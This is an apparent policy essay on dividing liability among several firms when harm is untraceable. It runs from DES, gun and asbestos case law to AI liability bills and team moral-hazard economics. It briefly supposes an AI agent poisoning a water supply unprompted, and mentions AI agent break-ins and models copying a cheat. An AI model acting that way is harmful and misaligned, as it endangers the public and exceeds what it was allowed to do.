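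Guns failed too. Stephen Fox was shot by a friend and permanently disabled, and nobody ever found the gun. He and relatives of people killed with handguns argued that manufacturers had sold so carelessly that they fed an illegal market. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), a federal jury found that 15 of 25 manufacturers had been careless and awarded damages against three. It valued the injuries to Fox and his mother at $4 million and charged each company its share of national handgun sales:

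| Company | National share | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| American Arms | 0.23% | $9,000 |
| Beretta | 6.03% | $241,000 |
| Taurus | 6.80% | $272,000 |

Together the manufacturers owed $522,000, or about 13% of the loss. The award did not stand, because the New York judges held that the manufacturers owed the victims no duty of care. Several sales, and often a theft, separated a manufacturer from a shooting, and the plaintiffs had not shown how much careless marketing had added to the danger from guns in general.

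The court also refused to divide damages by market share. Hausman, writing in a firearms trade magazine, quotes the court as saying that "guns are not identical, fungible products". The judges added that investigators can often identify a gun's maker, and that the companies had marketed their guns differently. This last point seems decisive because the alleged wrong was careless marketing, and a small company that supplied corrupt dealers could have done more harm than a large one that did not.

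The exceptions show that the outcome can depend on the unit of measurement. In 2001 a federal court in New York let well owners rely on market shares against oil companies whose petrol had contaminated groundwater with the additive MTBE. MTBE made up between 2% and 15% of a gallon, but a given quantity of it is equally dangerous whoever sold it. Another court refused to apply the market-share theory to benzene because petrol's benzene content ranged from zero to 5%. Measuring benzene instead of petrol would have solved that problem too. Rostron reasonably concludes that judges can use the test to reach either answer.

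In later MTBE rulings, the judge noted that petrol from many refiners mixes in pipelines and storage tanks, so one spill might contain petrol from every supplier, and each would have contributed to the harm. In the DES cases, by contrast, most of the companies had nothing to do with any one woman's injury.

Wisconsin went furthest, extending the Collins approach to lead paint in 2005. In *Thomas ex rel. Gramling v. Mallett*, its Supreme Court let a plaintiff who had lived as a child in homes containing old paint use the approach against the companies that made the pigment. The lower court had refused because he could sue his landlords. A dissenting judge objected that the decision made Wisconsin the only state to apply collective liability in such lead-paint cases, and warned that some companies might pay for an injury they could not have caused. In 2011 the state legislature limited such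 claims to conditions close to those of the DES cases.

Rostron would drop the requirement of equal danger and have each company pay a risk-weighted share of damages, based on how much danger it created rather than how much it sold. Suppose two companies each sell half of a product, and one company's version is four times as dangerous. Out of 100 injuries, the more dangerous version causes about 80 and the other about 20. Under market shares, each company would pay for 50 injuries, so the safer company would pay two and a half times what it should. Under risk-weighted shares, they would pay for 80 and 20.

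The weights could come from tests of different vaccines or expert comparisons of brake pads. For guns, Rostron suggests using the cases that investigators have solved. If police traced 600 of 1,000 crime guns and 90 of the 600 came from one manufacturer, that manufacturer would pay for 15% of the harm done with the other 400, even if it had only 5% of sales. This assumes that untraced guns come from the same mix of manufacturers as traced ones. If criminals remove serial numbers more often from some brands, the method undercharges those brands. With AI, it would overcharge developers that search their own logs carefully, because more of the harms they cause would be traced.

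Rostron accepts that weighting cannot help when only one manufacturer's product was defective, when the victim met many different hazards, when nobody knows the product's age, or when it is unclear whether the product caused the injury at all. He had also worked on a brief for a gun-control group in Hamilton, so he was not a neutral observer. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law, expresses doubt that his kind of weighting is practical, and Spitz thought it too speculative.

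The difficulty of measuring danger does not seem enough reason to reject weighting products by it. Juries already assign percentages of fault to two careless drivers without any scientific basis for the numbers. But juries' errors about drivers tend to cancel out over many accidents, while a wrong weight for a product would recur in every claim about it.

### The Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch Supreme Court rejected market-share liability in 1992, also in a case about DES. Under the Dutch civil code, if a loss must have come from one of several wrongful acts, each wrongdoer is liable for all of it unless he proves that his act was not the cause. The court applied this rule to the drug companies. A woman had to show that DES had injured her and that the company she sued had wrongfully put it on the market at the relevant time, as others had, but she did not have to sue them all.

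The judges declined to use market shares because victims would then bear the share of any manufacturer that was bankrupt or had vanished. The woman in the earlier example could therefore collect the full $1 million from A alone. Drug companies and insurers later agreed to a compensation fund of about €38 million, and an Amsterdam court made the settlement binding in 2006.

British courts faced the issue in cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually decades after exposure. Many victims had breathed in the dust at several workplaces, and doctors could not tell which exposure had started the disease. In Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a careless employer was liable if it had materially increased the worker's risk. The judges meant this as a narrow exception, and they later confined it to exposures that cause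 harm in the same way, a limit similar to the American requirement that products be interchangeable.

In Barker v. Corus (2006), which involved bankrupt employers, the Lords decided by four votes to one that each employer should pay only for the share of the risk it had created, measured by factors such as the length and intensity of the exposure. If a man with a £200,000 claim had worked for ten years at a firm that still exists, 20 years at one that is now bankrupt and ten years self-employed, with similar exposure throughout, the surviving firm would owe a quarter, or £50,000.

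Parliament reversed this within three months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, the surviving firm owes the full £200,000, reduced if the man's own carelessness contributed to his exposure. The firm can then claim contribution, which means recovering what it paid beyond its share from the other liable parties. Judges normally set each party's share by how long it exposed the man. The Act covers only mesothelioma.

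In Sienkiewicz v. Greif (2011), an employer had raised a worker's risk of disease by about 18% above the risk she faced from asbestos in the general air. The employer was liable for the whole loss, even though the chance that its asbestos had caused her disease was only about 15% (18 in 118).

### Who pays for the missing defendant

Joint and several liability is much older than these cases. It usually applies to accidents in which the combined carelessness of several identified parties caused one injury. For example, a pedestrian hurt when two careless drivers collide can collect full damages from whichever driver has money or insurance.

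Contribution then divides the cost between the defendants. In the DES example under Judge Mollen's proposal, A might pay the full $1 million and then seek contribution from B. If a court divided the bill in proportion to their shares of sales, 40% and 25%, A would end up paying about $615,000 and B $385,000. Each would pay more than its own share because nobody can collect from D or the small firms. If B also went bankrupt, A would bear the entire loss. The victim would already have been paid, so A would bear the cost and risk of collecting from the others.

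A defendant that was barely at fault can have to pay most of the damages. In a case the Florida Supreme Court decided in 1987, a woman was hurt when her fiancé's vehicle struck hers on a Disney World ride. The jury put 14% of the fault on her, 85% on him and 1% on Disney. She had since married him and could not sue him, so Disney had to pay 86% of the damages.

Results like this helped turn state legislatures against the rule, and about forty states have now limited or abolished it, often with exceptions for deliberate wrongs or pollution. The effect depends on the state. Suppose one firm is 40% at fault for a $1 million injury and the firm responsible for the other 60% is bankrupt. The loss is $600,000 in medical bills and lost earnings plus $400,000 for pain and suffering.

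| Rule | The solvent firm pays | The victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| California since 1986: joint only for financial losses | $760,000 | $240,000 |
| Texas: joint only if more than half at fault | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Florida since 2006: several liability | $400,000 | $600,000 |

By contrast, Superfund, the 1980 federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites, makes owners, operators, transporters and firms that arranged for disposal liable even if they were careful. Since a 1983 case about an Ohio waste plant, courts have generally held each of them liable for the entire clean-up unless it can prove that the harm is divisible, meaning there is a reasonable basis for working out its part. A firm that has paid too much can seek contribution from the others, and judges then divide the bill using whatever factors they find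 fair. A firm that settles with the government is protected from contribution claims over the matters it settled, which rewards settling early.

The leading example of divisible harm is Burlington Northern v. United States (2009). A chemical distributor in California polluted its own land and an adjoining plot that it rented from two railway companies, then ran out of money. To find the railways' share of the cost, the trial judge multiplied their plot's share of the site (19%), the share of the operating years that the lease covered (45%) and the share of the pollution that came from the types of chemical spilled on the plot (about two thirds). The judge raised the result, roughly 6%, by half to allow for error. An appeal court held the railways liable for the full cost, but the US Supreme Court accepted the trial judge's rough figure of 9%, which left most of the bill with the government.

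The decisions are good evidence that judges will excuse a victim from naming the injurer if all the defendants were careless and their products equally dangerous, and that they will accept quite crude methods of dividing damages. Judges are much less willing to do so when products differ or when many independent people acted between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Legislatures may then overrule the courts to expand or restrict liability, as Parliament and Wisconsin's lawmakers did.

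Court decisions are poor evidence that liability made anyone more careful. American regulators ended the use of DES to prevent miscarriage in 1971, nine years before Sindell, so the ruling came too late to change how companies sold it. The majority predicted that liability would encourage safer products and the dissent predicted that it would discourage new drugs, but neither had data on companies' behaviour. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California did cite some evidence, noting that the price of a whooping-cough vaccine had risen from 11 cents to $11.40 a dose in four years, mostly to cover insurance, and that manufacturers had left the market. That evidence concerns price and supply, not safety. To learn whether liability prevents injuries, researchers would need accident records from before and after a change in the rule, which a court deciding one claim has little reason to collect.

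## How current law and bills would treat several AI developers

Most of the rules that would divide liability for an AI harm among several developers are still proposals. Until one passes, American victims have to rely on general tort law, and the Trump administration seems content with that. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new rules, although legal experts doubt that it is strong enough. The proposals differ a good deal on who pays when one developer is bankrupt. Nearly all of them assume that the victim knows which model caused the harm.

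Suppose an AI agent, without being told to, tampers with a city's water treatment plant and 200 people die. At $10 million a death, the loss is $2 billion. Investigators identify the model. One company, the original developer, trained it and released its parameters for anyone to download. A second company, the modifier, trained it further and removed a safeguard. A third, the host, sold access to the modified version. A jury assigns 40% of the responsibility to the original developer, 60% to the modifier, which is bankrupt, and none to the host.

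### When the model is known

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, a federal product liability bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would make a developer liable if it was careless in designing its product or warning about it, or if it broke an express promise. A developer would also be liable if a defect made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had been careful. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product or deliberately misused it.

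When a developer and a deployer both contributed, the bill would make each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally means answering for the whole loss, but courts would probably read this wording as several liability, so the original developer would owe 40%. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may have to pay whatever that developer would have owed. The host could therefore owe the modifier's 60% despite having done nothing wrong. It would have a right to recover the money from the modifier, but an insolvent modifier would be unable to pay. Hosts would have a good reason to check the finances of the firms whose models they sell.

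In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, offered state legislatures two model bills, which have no force unless adopted. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), would apply strict liability for catastrophic harm "jointly and severally to all frontier AI developers in the chain of development". A developer that paid the victims could then claim contribution from the others "based on proportionate causal contribution". Judges would consider how far each developer's work on the model's capabilities caused the harm, how much it shaped the version in use, and how close its actions were to the harm in time and function.

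The chain includes the maker of the base model, any developer that materially fine-tuned it, and any that released its parameters. It also covers distillation, so it could include both Meta and DeepSeek if someone misused the Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. But a firm counts as a frontier developer only if it has carried out a training run above a set size, provisionally 10²⁶ operations. A firm that has never done so is not liable under the Act, however dangerous its changes were. If such a firm modified the model, the original developer pays the full $2 billion and probably could not claim contribution under the Act, even if the modifier had money. Hosts, other deployers and users are exempt, though they remain liable under other law.

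Under the Act, a company that releases a model's parameters is also liable for any foreseeable catastrophic harm that the model, or models derived from it, cause within five years. Because the company cannot recall the copies, liability can mainly affect whether it releases the model and what safeguards it builds in beforehand.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* also covers smaller harms, and it applies to distributors and deployers as well as developers. They would be jointly and severally liable for a defective model, again with contribution by causal share, but only where their own conduct was a proximate cause. The host in the example would therefore not be liable. The original developer could avoid liability only by proving that the modifier changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the deaths.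 A company that publishes its model's parameters would struggle to prove this, because changes it should have known the release would enable do not count as unforeseeable.

OpenAI backed a bill in Illinois that would do nearly the opposite. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Senate Bill 3444), as introduced, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify for the protection, the developer must publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on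 the model at release.

The developer writes its own protocol, which must cover topics such as testing, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, and the developer can redact trade secrets. A careless developer could therefore be fully liable for $900 million of property damage but owe nothing for $1.1 billion.

In 2026 Colorado adopted relative fault for AI developers and deployers, making each liable for its own share of the harm. Its AI legislation covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it would not apply to a poisoned water supply. Relative fault would still apply in that case, because Colorado has used several liability for most injuries since 1986.

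The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs contribution between them. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data they don't use for work. The families could therefore sue, but the water company could not recover the cost of repairing its plant.

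The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer is also not liable if the defect probably arose after the product left its control. The original developer would argue that the modifier created the defect, and the families would reply that a safeguard so easy to remove was defective from the start.

The table covers cases where the original model was defective, its developer was careless but not reckless, and the open-source exclusion does not apply.

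| Rule | Original developer pays | Host pays | Families go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | $800 million | Up to $1.2 billion, in the modifier's place | Nothing, if the host can pay |
| ARCH Act | $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Illinois bill, if the developer published its documents | Nothing | Nothing | $2 billion |
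| Relative fault, as in Colorado | $800 million | Nothing | $1.2 billion |
| EU directive | $2 billion | Nothing, if it can name a liable firm in the EU | Nothing |

### When the model is unknown

Suppose investigators can establish only that the agent ran on one of three models, which three rival companies built separately. Under the ARCH Act, a chain of development consists of the developers behind one model, so the three companies form three chains, and the families cannot tell which to sue. The institute's product liability bill has the same problem.

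The chain does help if all three candidates are modified copies of one openly released model. The original developer would then belong to every chain, and the families would not need to know which copy caused the harm. This could be quite common, because investigators can often identify the original model when they cannot tell who modified it.

The ARCH Act also covers deaths that accumulate over a year, but only if the models responsible come from a single developer. If three developers' models each caused 50 deaths, no developer would reach the threshold of 100.

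The AI LEAD Act would also let a court hold a deployer liable in place of a developer that "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm", which could plausibly include a developer nobody can identify. If the host sent customers' requests to several companies' models and kept no record of which model handled which request, the families could sue the host. They would still have to show that the missing developer would have been liable, but the bill would let a court infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. An agent that poisons a water supply unprompted looks like such an accident. The families could not use this clause against the host if a criminal ran the model, because the criminal would then be the deployer.

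In Europe, a distributor can similarly be liable if it fails to name its supplier. European judges may also presume that a defect caused the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant must still show that the defect likely caused it. If three models are equally suspect, each has only a one-in-three chance of being responsible.

The directive allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through special schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when nobody can be held liable or the liable firms are insolvent.

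The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts sometimes presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. This presumption would have linked a known defendant to a harm, but it would not have identified which developer to sue. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such rules after the recent incidents and discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament.

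Newer American proposals respond to the break-ins of 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promises to hold developers accountable for "harms caused by their agents". The newsletter Transformer reports that another discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against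 third parties.

Someone has to match an agent to a developer before anyone can call it "their" agent. This was possible in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents because the companies eventually acknowledged them, so lawmakers reacting to those incidents understandably wrote about known developers. Trahan's draft and the SAFE AI Act had not been introduced as bills when they came out, and any federal bill not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

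Judges may therefore have to decide what happens when the model is unknown. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, and both model bills would leave other claims available. If only three models could plausibly have been involved and all three developers were careless, alternative liability may fit better than market-share liability. The Californian judges refused to use it for DES because most of the makers were not in court, but all three developers could be in court here. Each would then owe the families the full $2 billion unless it proved that its model was not involved.

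### Dividing damages by market share

Market-share liability does not require every company that might have caused a harm to be in court. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), Drexel University law professor Anat Lior argues that it suits AI because a few very large companies dominate the industry, so a handful of defendants would cover most of the market. Their systems also use similar methods, and some harms, such as those from AI-assisted gene editing, may appear only years later, as the cancers from DES did. Lior also makes the moral argument that companies that learn from each other's products and follow the same safety standards share some responsibility for a flawed one.

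Lior adds that the rule would encourage developers to document and track their products. This may be its greatest advantage. When only identified developers pay, a company's logs can hurt it and rarely help. Under California's version of market-share liability, companies whose models were not involved would have a reason to keep and search their logs, which could clear them, leaving fewer possible defendants. A court would need some assurance that the searches were thorough, since Anthropic's first search missed a case.

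The argument from similarity is weaker because two language models with the same architecture can differ greatly in danger, depending on their later training and safeguards. The models in Vaid's experiments differed widely in how readily they copied a cheat. Courts have usually required products to be interchangeable. Risk-weighted shares could correct for differences in danger, but somebody would have to measure how dangerous each model is for each kind of harm.

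It is also unclear how to measure an AI company's market share. DES makers all sold the same drug, so their shares could be measured in milligrams. An AI developer's share could be based on its number of users, the amount of text its models process, its revenue, or the computing power it uses for training. Suppose three companies face liability for a $10 billion harm. One runs a popular chatbot, another sells agents to businesses, and the third gives its models away. The amounts below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

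| Measure of share | Chatbot company pays | Business agent company pays | Open-weight company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $8 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Amount of use | $3 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Revenue | $4 billion | $6 billion | Nothing |
| Training compute | $5 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |

The right measure for dividing liability is the one that best tracks each company's chance of having caused the harm, which depends on the type of harm. For a break-in by an AI agent, the amount of agent activity seems reasonable. For advice on making a weapon, a single conversation is enough, so the model's knowledge and willingness to answer matter more than how many people use it for unrelated tasks. Each measure also gives companies a reason to reduce whatever it counts, so dividing liability by revenue would reward a company for giving a dangerous model away.

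All four measures could miss a model that has no customers. The Hugging Face break-in came mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released, so OpenAI's share based on sales of that model would have been zero.

Market share is hardest to measure for open-weight models. They have no sales, and downloads are a poor substitute because one copy may sit unused while another serves a million people. Careful criminals also have reason to prefer these models, so untraceable harm will tend to come from them.

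If a court divided untraceable harm according to each developer's share of total use, companies that host their models could pay for harm they did not cause. Suppose hosted models cause 90 of every 100 harms and open-weight models cause ten. Investigators trace 80% of the hosted models' harms, leaving 18 unexplained, but only 10% of the open-weight models' harms, leaving nine. Open-weight models then account for a third of the untraceable harm, although they caused only a tenth of all the harm.

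Market-share liability also relied on errors cancelling out over many claims. If equally dangerous DES injured 1,000 women, a company with 20% of the market would have about a 95% chance of having injured between roughly 175 and 225 of them. Errors can't cancel out this way after a single catastrophe. A developer with a 20% share would pay $400 million of the $2 billion loss, even though it had caused either all of the loss or none of it.

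This objection is stronger on grounds of fairness than of deterrence. A company deciding whether to buy a safeguard does not know whether there will be a disaster or who will cause it. If its share of liability matches its chance of being the culprit, its expected bill is the same whether it pays a fifth of the losses from every untraceable disaster or all the losses from a fifth of them. Smaller bills are also easier to pay, which helps when the full loss would bankrupt the firm responsible. But nobody knows how to match a developer's share to its risk for AI.

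### Negligence, causal uncertainty and the incentive not to look

Apportioning liability by market share also works differently depending on whether liability is strict. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, treats how to handle causal uncertainty as one of the questions that separate negligence from strict liability, and defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for AI.

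Suppose three developers have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only the smallest was careful. Under strict liability the careful developer still pays 20% of an untraceable loss, while under negligence it pays nothing and the victims collect only 80%. Negligence limits the harm from a loose rule about causation, as in Shavell's pollution example. But the court must then judge the care of every developer in the group, including those whose models had nothing to do with the disaster.

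Negligence also gives more weight than strict liability to benefits that a developer creates but cannot charge for. If a model is worth $5 billion to society, earns its developer $1 billion and causes $2 billion of expected harm, society is better off with it. But a strictly liable developer would lose money by releasing the model and so would keep it off the market. This objection applies to the ARCH Act, though the act covers only catastrophic harm.

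Ramakrishnan would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, he would let the plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help the families in the water case, where the model is known. It would not help plaintiffs identify which of three rival models caused a harm. Where several firms worked on one model, the jury would still have to decide whose carelessness to infer.

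He also criticizes liability more generally, including the negligence rule he prefers. Developers are best placed to discover their models' dangers, but the threat of a suit gives them a reason not to investigate or disclose them. He calls reliance on liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants government institutions or neutral experts to check in advance that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

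Ignorance can protect a developer by hiding evidence that it was careless or that its model was involved at all. Strict liability removes most of the first advantage, because the firm pays whether or not it knew of the danger. It doesn't remove the second, so a company would still have a reason not to search its own logs too closely.

The Illinois bill rewards developers for publishing safety reports, but it would make the first problem worse in one respect. A developer loses the bill's protection if it is reckless, which usually means ignoring a known risk. A developer that never ran a test that would have revealed the risk may not know about it, and so may keep its protection.

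The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would require developers to keep logs of model behaviour, test results and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case, which is called an adverse inference. Courts would also count inadequate testing before release as evidence that the model was defective, so a developer would not benefit from skipping tests.

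The reply is good, but it applies only to whether the model was defective. A missing log could support a finding that a developer monitored its model badly, but not that its model, rather than a rival's, poisoned the water. Legislators could extend the inference to which model caused the harm, so that a company that cannot account for its model's activity at the relevant time stays among the defendants. That would resemble Washington's DES rule, which assigns a larger share of liability to a company that cannot prove its sales. Open-weight models would need an exception or a separate rule, because their developers have no such logs.

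Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, objects that broad liability would leave judges and juries in different states to set technical standards after the fact, in a field they know little about. In 2025, he proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

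Ball's objection is strongest against negligence, where a jury must decide how much testing was enough. Strict liability avoids that question, but dividing an untraceable harm would raise others just as technical, such as how dangerous each model was. Ball's alternative resembles the Illinois bill, with the important difference that someone other than the developer would judge the precautions. It also answers part of Ramakrishnan's criticism, since an inspector can demand tests that a developer would prefer not to run. However, certified developers would be protected from claims over misuse, and victims of untraceable harm might have nobody else to sue. Requiring developers to pay into a fund as a condition of certification could address this.

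## Economic models of dividing damages among several firms

Economists judge a rule for dividing damages by how much a firm's expected payment falls when that firm alone takes more care. The firm has the right incentive if its expected payment falls by as much as the expected harm does. Most rules for untraceable harm fail this test under strict liability, but some of them pass it under negligence.

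### All-or-nothing proof

Under the "more likely than not" test, a civil court awards full damages if the probability that the defendant caused the loss is above 50%, and nothing otherwise. In *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (1985), Shavell showed that this threshold can lead injurers to take too little or too much care.

In the earlier example, AI causes 30,000 of the 130,000 frauds each year. If one strictly liable developer's model is behind all 30,000, the probability that it caused any given victim's loss is 23%. That is too low to prove causation, so the developer pays nobody. A safeguard that prevented 10,000 frauds would save it nothing in damages.

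Suppose the model causes 150,000 frauds on top of the other 100,000. There is then a 60% chance that the model caused any given victim's loss, so the developer pays all 250,000 victims, including 100,000 people it never harmed. If it prevents 50,000 of the model's frauds, the chance drops to exactly half and it owes nothing. Preventing 50,000 losses saves it from paying for 250,000, so it would spend up to five times the value of the losses prevented.

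Shavell's remedy is proportional liability, under which each victim recovers her loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. The developer would pay for 23% of 130,000 losses in the first case and 60% of 250,000 in the second, or 30,000 and 150,000 losses, which is the harm it did. But the court has to know how much fraud there would have been without the model, which is hard to estimate when data on AI-assisted crime are so limited, as Bengio and colleagues found.

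### Sharing an untraceable disaster

Suppose developers A, B and C each have a 0.4% chance a year of causing a $100 billion disaster. If nobody can trace the disaster to one of them, each has a one-in-three chance of being responsible, so none of them pays under the ordinary standard of proof. The law could instead hold them strictly liable and divide the loss.

The three firms together cause $1.2 billion of expected harm a year. With half the market, A expects to pay $600 million of it. If A alone buys the $200 million safeguard, total expected harm falls to $900 million and A's share to $450 million, which saves A only $150 million. B would save $90 million by buying the safeguard and C $60 million, so none of them buys it. If the firms instead split damages equally, each would save $100 million by buying the safeguard, which is still less than it costs.

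Under the risk-weighted shares that Rostron proposed for unequally dangerous products, C instead saves the full $300 million of harm that the safeguard prevents. Before C buys the safeguard, it accounts for a third of the total risk and expects to pay $400 million. Afterwards it accounts for a ninth and expects to pay $100 million out of $900 million.

| Rule for untraceable harm under strict liability | A saves | B saves | C saves | Who buys? |
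|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing proof | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
| Market shares | $150 million | $90 million | $60 million | Nobody |
| Equal contribution | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | Nobody |
| Risk-weighted shares | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million | All three |

Risk weighting is proportional liability with several defendants. If firm *i* causes a disaster with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the probabilities for the whole industry add up to *P*, its share of each loss *h* is *p<sub>i</sub>/P*. Its expected bill is

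*P* × (*p<sub>i</sub>/P*) × *h* = *p<sub>i</sub>h*

The industry total cancels out, so the firm pays for its own expected harm whatever its rivals do. This calculation assumes that disasters are rare and independent.

Under market shares, by contrast, a firm pays for its sales multiplied by the industry's average danger per sale. Each percentage point of the market costs $12 million a year, whoever holds it. That suited DES, which was equally dangerous whoever made it. Market share liability therefore charges firms for selling more but gives them little reason to take care. If C adds a safeguard, its sales stay the same and only the industry average falls, so A and B get 80% of the benefit.

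Charging every firm the same amount per point of market share also gives firms the wrong incentives about how much to sell when their products differ in danger. C causes $20 million of expected harm per point and A only $8 million. If expected harm grows with sales, charging both $12 million per point encourages C to expand and A to shrink.

Market shares look much better as a supplement to tracing. When investigators trace 60% of disasters, the safeguard saves each firm $180 million in traced claims, $20 million less than it costs. Dividing damages from the other 40% by market share adds savings of $60 million for A, $36 million for B and $24 million for C, so all three buy it. C gains only $4 million, however, and if investigators traced half of all disasters, only A would buy. The calculation assumes that investigators trace each firm's disasters equally often, and that no firm can lower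 its own tracing rate by keeping fewer logs.

Risk weighting needs much more information. Suppose C buys the safeguard while A and B have none, and evaluators credit C with cutting its annual risk of catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.25%, when the true risk is now 0.1%. C then saves about $186 million, which is less than the safeguard cost. Evaluators would have to recognise at least 57% of the real improvement for the safeguard to pay for itself. Nobody today can measure a one-in-250 annual chance of catastrophe from an AI model nearly that accurately. But a firm's incentive to take care depends on whether its share of damages reliably falls when it does something useful. A crude score might achieve that for well-understood precautions, such as keeping test agents off the internet.

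### Why no division of a fixed total works

The three firms' savings add up to $300 million in both the market-share and equal-contribution rows of the table, as they would under any fixed shares that add up to 100%. A firm buys only if it saves at least $200 million, so at most one of the three would buy under fixed shares.

Bengt Holmstrom proved a much more general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a group whose members each choose how hard to work, where outsiders can observe only the group's total output. He showed that if a rule divides that output among the members using only the total, it cannot lead every member to choose the level of effort that is best for the group.

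*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) explains why a team whose members divide exactly what they produce cannot deter all of them from slacking. To deter one member, the pay rule must cut his pay by at least as much as slacking saves him. Because nobody knows who slacked, the rule must cut everyone's pay in the same way. At the best level of effort, a member who slacks slightly saves almost exactly what the team loses. A team of three would therefore have to lose about $3 in pay for every $1 of lost output, but members who divide exactly what they produce lose only $1 between them. The argument also covers irregular rules, including those under which pay jumps when total output reaches a target.

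Untraceable harm has the same structure, with a loss to divide instead of earnings. The result does not apply to risk-weighted shares because the court uses information about each developer as well as the total harm. Relying on that information makes the rule attractive but difficult to apply.

Another solution is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the harm. Holmstrom concluded that someone outside the team could then be useful by running an incentive scheme that does not balance. According to Justia's *Injury and Accident Law*, strict liability can work if each injurer faces 100% of the damages, rather than 100% being split among them. Each developer would then owe $100 billion after any untraceable disaster, and each would save the full $300 million by buying the safeguard. But before anyone bought it, a developer would expect to pay $1.2 billion a year, three times the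 harm it causes, which could drive useful firms out of the market. Some levies on a whole group also rest on the idea that payments need not add up to the harm.

Better measurement of outcomes could also help. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that an efficient rule with a balanced budget generally exists if output has enough measurable dimensions. For three developers that each choose one level of care, two dimensions would be enough. Investigators might count break-ins and frauds separately and use the pattern to reward care. This seems possible for frequent, small harms whose mix differs between developers, but there would be no cases to count for a catastrophe that has never happened.

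Holmstrom's remedy assumes that team members care only about their average payoff. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that the remedy can fail when members dislike risk, but that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result, can sometimes succeed with a balanced budget. A court could hardly justify bankrupting two developers and sparing a third because doing so improves incentives.

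### Negligence does better, if courts can see care

*Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) finds that a negligence rule leads all firms to take care, however damages are divided among the careless ones. This holds if courts require the right level of care and make every careless firm jointly liable.

Suppose a court requires the $200 million safeguard. It holds careless developers jointly liable for the harm their missing safeguards would have prevented, $300 million a year for each developer. The careless firms then divide the damages by market share.

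If all three are careless, A expects to pay $450 million, B $270 million and C $180 million. A and B do better to buy the safeguard, which removes their liability. C would rather pay its $180 million, but once A and B are careful, C alone is liable and its bill rises to $300 million. C therefore buys the safeguard too. The same market shares failed to produce this result under strict liability.

Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, proves by contradiction that two firms will not both choose to be careless if their payments together cover the whole harm and the required care is worth its cost. If both chose to be careless, each would be paying less than it would cost to be careful. The whole harm would then be less than the total cost of care, so the care would not be worth its cost.

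This no longer holds under several liability. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, found a number of common-law rules for apportioning damages inefficient, and their later survey explains why several liability fails here. A careless firm owes only its own share, and no one pays the share assigned to a careful firm. In the example, C never owes more than $180 million, so it never buys. Because C is careless, A would owe at least $300 million if it did not buy, so it buys. With A careful and C careless, B would owe only 30% of the $600 million in damages, or $180 million, so B does not buy either. Under strict liability, the choice between joint liability and several liability does not affect care as long as every firm can pay.

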